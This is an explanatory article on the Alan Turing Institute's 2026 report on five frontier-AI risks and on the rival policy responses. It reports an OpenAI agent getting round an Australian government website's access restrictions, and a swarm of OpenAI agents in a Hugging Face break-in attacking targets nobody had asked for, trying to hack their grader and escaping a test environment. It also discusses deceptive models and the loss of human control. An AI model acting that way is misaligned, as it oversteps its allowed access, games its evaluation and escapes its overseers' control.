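# The Alan Turing Institute's 2026 report on five priority risks from frontier AI

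## The Alan Turing Institute and its September 2026 report

*Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward* is a report on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for AI and data science, published it on 23 September 2026. The institute names five priority threats: cyberattacks, democratic instability, misalignment, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. It also calls for new research, binding rules and international testing. The day before, the British prime minister had told the United Nations that warnings about AI must be heeded. The heads of several leading AI companies also backed a slowdown in their industry that month.

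This account of the report relies on quotations and paraphrases in news coverage, mainly *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* from Qazinform, Kazakhstan's news agency, and *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* from the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

Qazinform gives the report the short title above, but NDTV gives a much longer one, which begins "Frontier AI poses credible near-term risks" and includes demands for research, regulation, verification and international cooperation. NDTV's version was probably the headline of the institute's announcement, since a full sentence containing the recommendations is more like a press release headline than a report title. Both outlets describe a Turing report with the same concerns, and there is no sign of a second document.

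### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with the systems built on them. The UK government paper *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) applies the phrase to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 that mostly meant very large transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Because the definition is relative, the set of models keeps changing. A system at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, and a law written for "frontier AI" would cover different products each year unless its drafters fixed a threshold.

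An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and alter, and its developer cannot recall it once it is released. The government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Even if a company guards its newest model carefully, one with similar hacking skills may be free to download about half a year later.

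An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a browser or a command line, under little supervision. LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines* reports an example from a speech by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. An OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines when it reached an Australian government website that restricted its access. It found another way in, though nobody had asked it to. The Australian government knows of no access to personal medical records and has no evidence of a wider compromise.

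The same episode is a small case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Here the system pursued an ordinary goal by unintended means. Misalignment requires neither malice nor great intelligence. Qazinform reports that the institute's researchers warn that behavioural risks are already present in existing systems and do not require superintelligent AI.

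NDTV quotes the institute's definition of superintelligence as systems that "exceed human abilities across almost all important cognitive tasks". Qazinform's paraphrase omits "almost" and "important", which sets a much higher bar, so the quotation is the better guide. The institute calls the arrival of such systems within five years a "realistic possibility", which is well short of a prediction. NDTV's headline also combines two separate claims. In the passage NDTV quotes, the five-year timeframe applies to the emergence of superintelligence. Loss of human control could follow if AI systems devise strategies that institutions cannot evaluate and act faster than organisations can respond.

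### The five threats

In plain words, the five are these.

- Cyberattacks: AI is changing how fast and how cheaply people can attack computer systems.
- Democratic instability: future systems could run influence campaigns, tailored to individuals, against democratic institutions.
- Misalignment: AI systems do things that nobody who built or used them intended.
- Loss of meaningful human control: people remain in charge on paper but can no longer assess the evidence for an AI system's proposal, challenge it or enforce an alternative.
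- Chemical and biological misuse: somebody uses AI to help make or spread a chemical or biological weapon.

According to Qazinform and NDTV, the report is a statement of priorities from a national research body, and the institute plans a major research programme on AI security to accompany it. Neither outlet mentions new experiments or model tests, so the weight the report deserves depends on evidence that others have gathered and, to some extent, on who issued it.

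### The institute and its funder

The Turing began in 2015 as the national institute for data science and added artificial intelligence to its remit in 2017. Its headquarters are in the British Library in London. A board of trustees governs the institute and consists of independent members and one nominee from each founding member, including the University of Edinburgh, according to the university's *Jane Hillston appointed to the Turing's Board of Trustees* (2024). The institute is not a ministry or a regulator, and it cannot compel AI companies to do anything.

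Most of the government's influence over the institute comes through funding. The main funder is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes public research funds. Arab48's *فشل وضعف في الأداء* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, puts the institute's current UKRI grant at £100 million over five years from 2024. Companies also fund some of the work. According to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*, Meta, which develops frontier models, provided $1 million through the institute to place AI experts in public services.

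UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, published in spring 2026, credited the institute with scientific excellence but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers asked for a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and UKRI wanted a plan by September 2026. Ministers had pressed for the same focus since July 2025, and by Computer Weekly's count the institute had already closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit it.

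George Williamson was the incoming chief executive when the report came out. Jean Innes had resigned from the post in September 2025, and Mark Girolami had served as acting head. In July 2026 the Alan Turing Institute also advertised for a chief scientific officer, who would have to be eligible for Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance. The advertisement ran until 2 August, seven weeks before the report came out.

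The report appeared in the month of UKRI's deadline. The institute was under new management and its funder had told it to concentrate on security, so it had good reason to publish something on security and to make the subject sound urgent. This is a reason to check the report's claims against other evidence, but only a weak reason to think them wrong. A separate public body with its own budget already works on many of the same risks.

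### The AI Security Institute

That body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has a name similar to the Turing's but is wholly part of the government. AISI says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Rishi Sunak announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Until the summer of 2026 it sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 21 July the government announced that it would scrap that department and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). AISI's own website still named the old department in October, so both descriptions are in use.

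The AI Security Institute (AISI) stands out for its access to leading models, which its staff test before public release and again after launch. Eastern Eye lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies whose models AISI examines. AISI describes research on how far AI can assist cyberattacks, how reliably systems behave as intended, how to keep control of systems that are somewhat misaligned, and how AI could influence people's views. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. UKRI's grant to the Turing averages £20 million a year, less than a third of that, although the Turing has other income.

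AISI's researchers have usually run the models they publish findings about, sometimes before anyone else outside the companies that made them. The Turing is better placed to bring together work from universities, industry and the security services, and to recommend where research money should go. Its September report is a list of priorities, which is a different kind of evidence from a test result.

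AISI's access is vulnerable because companies grant it voluntarily. The legal commentary site Mondaq notes that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, a first for a major model. UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*, summarising a Guardian article, says leading laboratories had asked that AISI receive their models only after its American counterpart had checked them. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed putting AISI on a statutory footing, and OpenAI has suggested giving it a central role in any new British regime.

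### July to September 2026

The report came out during an argument that had grown all summer. The Australian break-in earlier that year, which Narayan described, was part of the background, and Qazinform mentioned it at the end of its article on the report. Some of the dates below are approximate.

- Summer: OpenAI was dealing with the aftermath of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sky News' *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) quotes its response: stricter alignment requirements, more isolated test environments and less internet access. OpenAI had also delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra, over several weeks while it strengthened protections.
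- About 9 September: researchers' warnings reached the general press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that it could happen by the end of the decade.
- Some days later: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted their support. NDTV describes the proposal as a pause, but the words that Mondaq quotes ask for a slower pace.
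- The week of 14 September: King Charles convened a meeting on AI.
- 22 September: Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*, promised to put AI at the heart of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and to seek a single set of global principles and standards. Hours earlier, in the same hall, President Trump had again dismissed concerns about AI as a "hoax".
- 23 September: the Turing published its report. Altman was due to address the UN Security Council the same day.

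More than 20 national leaders, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI ahead of the assembly, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea.

Much of the debate in September had come from the companies or people who had worked for them, and had focused on extinction. Williamson seems to have had this in mind. In remarks published in Russian in Vesti.ru's *Институт Тьюринга* (2026), he granted that questions about humanity's long-term future deserve attention, but objected to technology companies alone leading the discussion and to basing it on the most extreme scenarios. He argued that enough is known about many of the serious risks to act on them now.

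## What the report argues, and how its five risks compare with other lists

The long title that NDTV gives the Turing's report, which runs from near-term risks to international cooperation, nearly summarizes its argument. That title was probably not the headline of the institute's announcement, because K-News' *Люди могут потерять контроль над ИИ в ближайшие 5 лет* (2026), an article from Kyrgyzstan, links to an announcement with a different headline, about a practical agenda. The argument, with details added from press coverage, is roughly as follows.

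1. There is "broad consensus" that catastrophic risk from AI is a realistic possibility in the short to medium term.
2. Existing AI systems already show risky behaviour, and this does not depend on superintelligence.
3. People know enough about many of the serious risks to act on them, and uncertainty about the long term is no reason to wait.
4. So governments and researchers should start now on research, binding rules and verification.

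Qazinform quotes the first premise and paraphrases the second. The third combines a remark by Williamson with a point that Vesti.ru attributes to the institute's experts.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise. If today's systems already misbehave, there is something to study and regulate even if superintelligence never arrives, so a reader who rejects the first premise can still accept most of the conclusion. The first premise mainly makes the possible harm greater, which matters most for the costly parts of the programme. An international testing regime, for example, would be hard to justify if the worst outcome were an agent that gets into a restricted website.

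The third premise is easier to dispute, because knowing that a risk exists is different from knowing how to reduce it. The institute itself says that scientists have yet to establish whether anyone can safely shut down a deployed AI system. That uncertainty is a much better reason for research than for binding rules. Rishi Sunak made this point as prime minister in October 2023, when he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. One reply is that a rule can require companies to run tests and report the results before anyone knows what the tests will find.

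The argument also needs a premise that isn't in the quotations, that delay would do serious harm. If AI improved slowly, a government could fund research for ten years and then legislate, but waiting looks much worse if superintelligence might arrive within five. The case for acting now therefore depends partly on superintelligence, even though the case for acting at all does not.

Williamson objects to a debate that technology companies lead alone and that starts from the most extreme scenarios. His objection fits the second premise. Press coverage of his institute's report then led with the report's most extreme scenario.

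### The research agenda

Qazinform lists six subjects the institute wants researched: containment (technical limits on what an AI system can reach or affect), AI-assisted cyber defence, information integrity, agent safety, biological threats, and the verification of entire AI systems. Verification would cover the model and the people, organisations and processes around it. K-News adds that these checks should apply to systems after launch.

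Most of the six items on the research list match one of the five threats. Cyber defence corresponds to cyberattacks and information integrity to democratic instability, while agent safety and containment both relate to misalignment. Chemical weapons are among the threats but missing from the list, perhaps only because a journalist shortened it.

Loss of meaningful human control is harder to classify. Part of the danger is that organisations may hand decisions to an AI system because it is fast and usually right. A better-behaved model would not remove that temptation and might strengthen it. Of the six subjects, only whole-system verification deals directly with how organisations behave, so addressing this part of the danger depends heavily on an idea that the coverage still describes fairly vaguely.

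The institute also plans a major research programme on the security risks of transformative AI, a term that usually means AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The name implies a focus on future systems, whereas the second premise is about existing ones. The programme could cover both, but the share of work on existing systems would show how seriously the institute takes its claim that the problems have already arrived. The coverage gives neither a budget nor a start date.

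### What the five years refer to

The quotations in NDTV show that the institute's five-year timeframe applies only to the arrival of superintelligence. The institute separately warns of a possible loss of control to systems whose strategies institutions cannot evaluate, but that warning is conditional and has no date.

Much of the press merged the two claims. NDTV's opening sentence applies the quoted words "realistic possibility" to the loss of control over superintelligence, instead of to its arrival. RIA Novosti's *Ученые предупредили о риске потери контроля над ИИ в течение пяти лет* (2026) opens by reporting that people may lose control within five years, but supports this with a quotation only about superintelligence emerging. The Russian agency also prints a summary by its own AI tool at the top of the article. In that summary, AI systems may gain more decision-making power, and this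 *will* lead to a loss of human control.

Channel One's *Институт Алана Тьюринга* (2026), from Russian state television, made a different mistake and reported that experts say superintelligent systems will appear in that time. K-News also says the specialists expect such systems soon, but it includes the authors' warning that loss of control is one possible course of events and not a precise forecast. 360.ru's *Ученые допустили потерю контроля над ИИ* (2026) was the most careful. Its first sentence says that control may weaken substantially *if* development produces machines that surpass people at most important cognitive tasks, although its headline omits this condition.

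### What "realistic possibility" means

"Realistic possibility" has a technical meaning in British government. Intelligence analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick, which ties set phrases to numerical ranges so that readers interpret them the same way. On that scale, "unlikely" means about 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" about 40 to 50 per cent, and "likely" about 55 to 75 per cent. An official who applied the scale to the Turing's sentence would take it to mean that superintelligence by 2031 is almost as likely as not.

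The institute probably did not mean that. The quoted passages contain no number and no reference to the yardstick. The institute also uses the phrase for catastrophic risk, on which it claims broad consensus. On the intelligence scale, that would mean experts broadly agree that the odds of catastrophic risk in the short to medium term are nearly even, and there is no sign of such agreement. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent for human extinction within a decade made headlines as alarming. The comparison is loose because catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but the everyday sense of the phrase (a chance too large to ignore) fits the quotations much better.

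The wording is still unfortunate. The institute's funder wants it to concentrate on security and defence, so many of its intended readers will know the scale. A number, or a note that none was intended, would have helped them.

Some invented figures show how far the headline is from the text. The first is a 45 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years, as on the intelligence reading. Each later figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

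| Step | Illustrative chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent systems emerge within five years | 45% | 45% |
| Organisations hand them important decisions | 60% | 27% |
| People can neither evaluate their strategies nor respond in time | 50% | 13.5% |
| People lose control as a result | 40% | 5.4% |

These assumptions put the chance of loss of control at about 5 per cent, though a reader of the headlines might think it was 45. Starting from a 15 per cent chance of superintelligence instead of 45 gives just under 2 per cent. Starting from 45 per cent and assuming 80 per cent at every later step gives about 23 per cent. The result depends heavily on guesses, so none of these numbers is fit to quote as an estimate. But the last figure in the chain can never be higher than the first, and it will be lower unless every later step is certain.

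The 5.4 per cent estimate could be too high or too low. For the headlines to be right, all four steps would have to happen within the five years, and if superintelligence arrived in the fourth year there would be little time for the rest. But the quoted warning about strategies that institutions cannot evaluate does not mention superintelligence, and a less capable system that works very fast in a narrow field, such as trading or network defence, might meet the same conditions. If the chance of losing control without superintelligence were 4 per cent, that route would add about 2 percentage points to the 5.4 (4 per cent of the remaining 55). Long chains of steps can also make an outcome look less likely than it is, particularly when someone forgets that one step makes the next more likely. For example, an organisation that has already handed over its decisions may have lost the staff who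 could have checked them.

### How much consensus there is

The institute's consensus claim is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only the possibility of catastrophic risk. People who put the chance at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both accept it, but they would disagree about almost everything that follows, including how much to spend and whether to slow development down.

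On that modest reading the claim is plausible, and it marks a large change in tone since 2023. Computer Weekly reports that the British government's paper on frontier AI that October called for more research because experts did not agree on the technology's potential negative impacts. Sunak said at the time that people need not lose sleep over loss of control, and that some experts thought it would never happen. In the same year, one of the Turing's theme leads described existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, as "certainly not imminent". That was one researcher's opinion, not the institute's position, and it does not strictly contradict the 2026 report, since a danger can be remote in 2023 and a realistic possibility by 2031.

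There is much less agreement on how likely a loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that opinions vary widely. It came out in February, before the summer's incidents, and some of those experts may have changed their minds since. Few people at that time denied that the possibility deserves study.

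Politicians are further apart, which matters because an international testing regime needs governments to agree. President Trump rejects the concerns outright. According to Channel One, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, considers the prospect of AI destroying humanity hazy but thinks AI could well do real damage. His position is compatible with the second premise, but not with strong support for the first.

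### The choice of five

Two earlier lists make useful comparisons. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, carried a notice that it did not represent government policy. It groups dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, according to *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects.

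| Risk | Turing, 2026 | UK government, 2023 | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Influence on public opinion and democracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes, under dual-use science | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment | Yes, separately | Within loss of control | Within loss of control |
| Disruption of jobs | No | Yes | Yes |
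| Concentration of market power | No | Yes | No separate heading |
| Unfair treatment of people | No | Yes | No separate heading |
| Fraud and other crime | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable output | No | No separate heading | Yes |

All five of the Turing's threats appear in some form in both of the other documents. This agreement is weaker support for the Turing's list than it looks, because some of the same people and institutions contributed to more than one of the documents. The Turing was one of the organisations that reviewed the international report. Bengio and Alexander Babuta, who then ran the Turing's centre for security research, were both on the panel of experts who commented on the 2023 paper. The panel also included Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic forecasts, but its members did not endorse the text.

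The clearest difference among the shared risks is that the Turing report separates misalignment from loss of control. The 2023 paper combined them, describing a loss of control in which people hand power to misaligned systems or the systems themselves act to reduce human control. Separating them seems better, because each can occur without the other. The OpenAI agent that got around the Australian website's restrictions was misaligned in a small way, but humans remained in charge of it. A ministry could effectively lose control to a system that follows its instructions perfectly, if nobody there can judge the system's advice any longer.

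The omissions are more debatable. The Turing's list leaves out jobs, unfair treatment and the concentration of market power. It also excludes ordinary crime, such as fraud and the production of child abuse images, which an annex to the 2023 paper listed among the most likely harms. According to that annex, generative AI was expected mostly to amplify existing dangers up to 2025, and to make some of them faster and larger, rather than create wholly new ones. Critics at the time told Computer Weekly that the government still paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms already under way. They could make a stronger case against the 2026 list, since the Turing dropped most of the societal harms that the government had included.

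The five risks also omit plain error. 360.ru mentions a report that the United States nearly began a military operation against a Chinese vessel because a document prepared with a neural network was wrong. Misalignment does not really describe such a case, because a system can make a factual mistake without pursuing a goal its users did not intend. Loss of meaningful human control might cover the officers' trust in the document. The international report takes the simpler approach of listing unreliability under its own heading.

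The shorter list can reasonably be defended. The institute was told to focus on national resilience, security and defence, so it naturally chose threats of that kind, and economists and competition authorities already work on jobs and markets. The press coverage describes no scoring method or expert vote behind the choice, so "priority" is best understood as what the institute thinks it and the government should work on first, not as a ranking of how much harm AI will do.

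The concentration of power is the hardest omission to defend on those grounds, because it is directly relevant to the risks that the Turing Institute did choose. A few companies decide whether the AI Security Institute may test their models. If a country's public services came to depend on one of those companies, ministers would find it harder to reject its systems' advice or switch suppliers, even if every model behaved as its developer intended.

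## The rival positions

In autumn 2026, people disagreed about how to respond to the rapid improvement of AI, though hardly anyone disputed that it was happening. ControlAI, a British campaign group, wanted to ban superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive wanted to slow progress towards it, and a group of academics wanted to reform the institutions that have to cope with powerful AI. President Trump wanted no new restrictions while the United States was racing China. The Turing Institute's proposals for research, binding rules and verification overlap with several of these positions but match none.

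### Ban superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a ban is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to draft it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and seldom have government support. The clauses described below are from the draft ControlAI published before Sobel introduced the bill, so some details may have changed.

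The Turing defines superintelligence by comparing AI with human ability, while ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines it by the harm it could do to the state. Under the bill, a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Prosecutors would not have to prove that it outperforms people at almost everything. The bill might therefore cover a narrow program that could disable military communications, but it would exclude a system that surpassed every living scientist and could not threaten the state.

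A ban that covered only finished superintelligence might come too late for anyone to enforce it. The bill therefore also covers "precursors", which it divides into three groups.

- Resources: the minister must list computing power as one. Large suppliers would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose.
- Skills: the draft names cyberattack, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid material improvements in these skills.
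- Accelerants: the main one is automated AI research, in which AI shapes the aims or methods of the work and no person approves each important stage in advance. Pursuing this deliberately would be a crime.

Individuals who developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research.

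Under the draft's rules on skills, a developer who neglected the precautions would face a fine. But the draft also treats work designed to materially improve one of the four skills as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries the life sentence. That might catch a British security firm that trained an AI agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals did. The Turing wants more research on AI-assisted cyber defence, some of which requires this skill. California Insider quotes ControlAI's Andrea Miotti as saying that a ban could leave many benign specialised uses of AI alone, but the draft would need a clearer exemption for that to be true of security testing.

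Sobel's main argument for the bill is that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". In The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he describes such a system as a threat actor in its own right, which no country could use as a weapon. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former Defence Secretary Des Browne compares it with the atomic bomb. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne points out that today's AI scientists offer no such reassurance, and that leading ones warn of the opposite.

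This makes him hopeful about diplomacy, because if nobody could control a superintelligence, no state would gain by building one and all of them would have a reason to agree not to. The bill would require the government to seek such a treaty and to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. Sobel concedes that this may not produce an agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, which Mondaq (2026) reports would also suspend AI development more generally until the country had safety regulations.

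Two Anthropic researchers drew much attention to the danger, although neither asked for a ban in the posts that the press quoted. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure under which it takes place, but did not call it fake. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his fear that self-improving AI will soon lead to "superhuman systems that can hack anything".

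Some people suspected marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. That answers the suspicion about his motives fairly well, but it doesn't affect whether his forecast is right.

Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company. His estimate of the chance of human extinction made headlines, but another part of the same post, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, is more useful to supporters of a ban. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Coming from someone in his position at a leading company, this strongly supports Sobel's main claim. It does not settle what to do, because someone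 could agree with him and want more time to find a plan.

Supporters of the ban accept the Turing Institute's premise that catastrophe is a realistic possibility, and they treat the misbehaviour of existing systems as an early warning. They also agree that people know enough to act. But they claim to know that nobody can control a superintelligence, so they would deny that research on containment and verification is an adequate response to one.

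### Slow the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more skilled swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

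Pacing, as he defines it, means that companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. It would not halt training or technical progress. He proposes introducing it in three steps, which could overlap.

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators, from groups such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
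2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments seek a deal with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and work out how to verify it.

The essay is most persuasive about how the extra time would be used. Amodei thinks the pause some campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study such behaviour, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk. This assumes that lessons from today's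 models will apply to stronger ones. The extra time would be less useful if a superintelligence went wrong in some entirely new way.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks for laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and that set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more broadly. His position on automated research is surprisingly close to ControlAI's, but he wants a speed limit, while the bill includes prison sentences. He still rejects a stop as infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not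 build AI safely.

Other industry leaders supported the September essay, though their positions differed. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already gone further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his statement that he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. ITPro's *AI risk decoded* reports that OpenAI dropped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September because the model's monitorability (how far people or tools can tell what an AI system is doing and why) had declined.

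Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Elon Musk at first responded only "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If a company kept building stronger models, withholding them would limit its sales more than its risks. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, for example, because the agents escaped from a test environment.

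People who doubt the companies' sincerity point to their plans to sell shares. In *AI*, Krieger's article in Jewish News, the Israeli AI executive Zeev Farbman says nobody should believe executives who talk of restraint while pursuing "trillion-dollar IPOs". If he is right, voluntary slowing will fail, which is a reason to want binding rules. Farbman does not draw that conclusion, but Amodei had largely reached it by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more basically to Anthropic's strategy of competing at the front and showing rivals that careful practices are worthwhile. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and Mowshowitz considers even the best practices on offer woefully inadequate.

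Amodei accepts all the Turing's premises. His second reason for pacing closely resembles the institute's claim that AI systems already misbehave. He is more confident than Sobel that researchers will find a way to keep control, and more worried about China winning the race than the Turing appears to be in its quoted remarks.

### Adapt institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a sufficiently powerful AI will overcome everything that normally slows change, such as regulation, professional habits and the inertia of organisations. The executives promise a century of progress in a few years, while the critics treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe. Others, at the opposite extreme, notice the obstacles but want to preserve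 existing institutions as they are. The three researchers want to take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. They published the essay on 10 November to announce STABL, a non-profit organisation that will do so.

Medicine is their main example. An optimist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials will still take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree with the sceptic about the delay but think the useful question is whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

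The position develops *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. They never meant "normal" to imply that its effects would be small. In the 2026 essay, they and Bommasani call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to happen only as fast as people and organisations change.

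They prefer to rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and they regard alignment as only one of many protections. The best argument for this is that highly capable models will probably remain widely available. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks. If Anthropic withholds a dangerous capability, a hospital may gain only about that much time before attackers can get it from an open-weight model. Good backups and a rehearsed recovery plan will help the hospital whichever company built the attacker's model.

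They also take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they doubt the usual measurements. Most tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check. AI has improved rapidly on these tasks, and the researchers see a widening gap between its performance on them and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

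This result is compatible with Amodei's report that AI is already speeding up its own development. Agents that cannot write a good paper can still write code and run experiments that people have chosen. A lot of AI research has a checkable goal, such as a lower error rate or a faster program, so the gap may matter less there than in most other fields. The rejected papers are good evidence that full automation had not arrived at the time of the test, but rather weak evidence about how long it will take.

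The argument from bottlenecks also works much better for benefits than for harms. A new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and hospital budgets, while an attacker can deploy a botnet without anyone's approval. But slow organisations do have some protection against the gradual loss of control that the Turing describes, because a ministry that takes ten years to adopt an AI adviser has more time to notice that it is giving up control.

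Kapoor and colleagues could accept the Turing's second and third premises, that existing systems cause trouble and that people know enough to start work. They do not need the first premise, about catastrophe, because most of their programme would be worthwhile even if it were false. They would reject any assumption that superintelligence, if it arrived, would automatically escape human institutions. They are close to the Turing on verification, which the institute applies to organisations as well as models.

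### Reject new guardrails

President Trump has argued his case mainly in slogans. He wrote in a September post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026). According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

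The serious argument behind the slogans is that the country with the best AI will gain a large military and economic advantage, and that its rivals will not stop. A rule slows down only those who obey it, so one that binds American companies gives China some of that advantage. Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech, an Israeli entrepreneur whom Krieger interviewed, makes this argument more carefully than the president does. She says the gap between the speed of AI development and people's ability to control it has become a genuine threat. But she calls technological superiority the free world's "insurance policy" and warns that a slowdown by the West alone would give leadership to authoritarian states that face no comparable restraints.

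Slowing also has an economic cost. Amodei's essay set off a fall in the shares of Nvidia, AMD and ASML, which supply the industry with chips or the machines to make them, as investors wondered whether data-centre spending would drop. The fall reflects investors' expectations and leaves out whatever the public might gain from fewer accidents, but it shows that a credible slowdown would cost some very large companies money.

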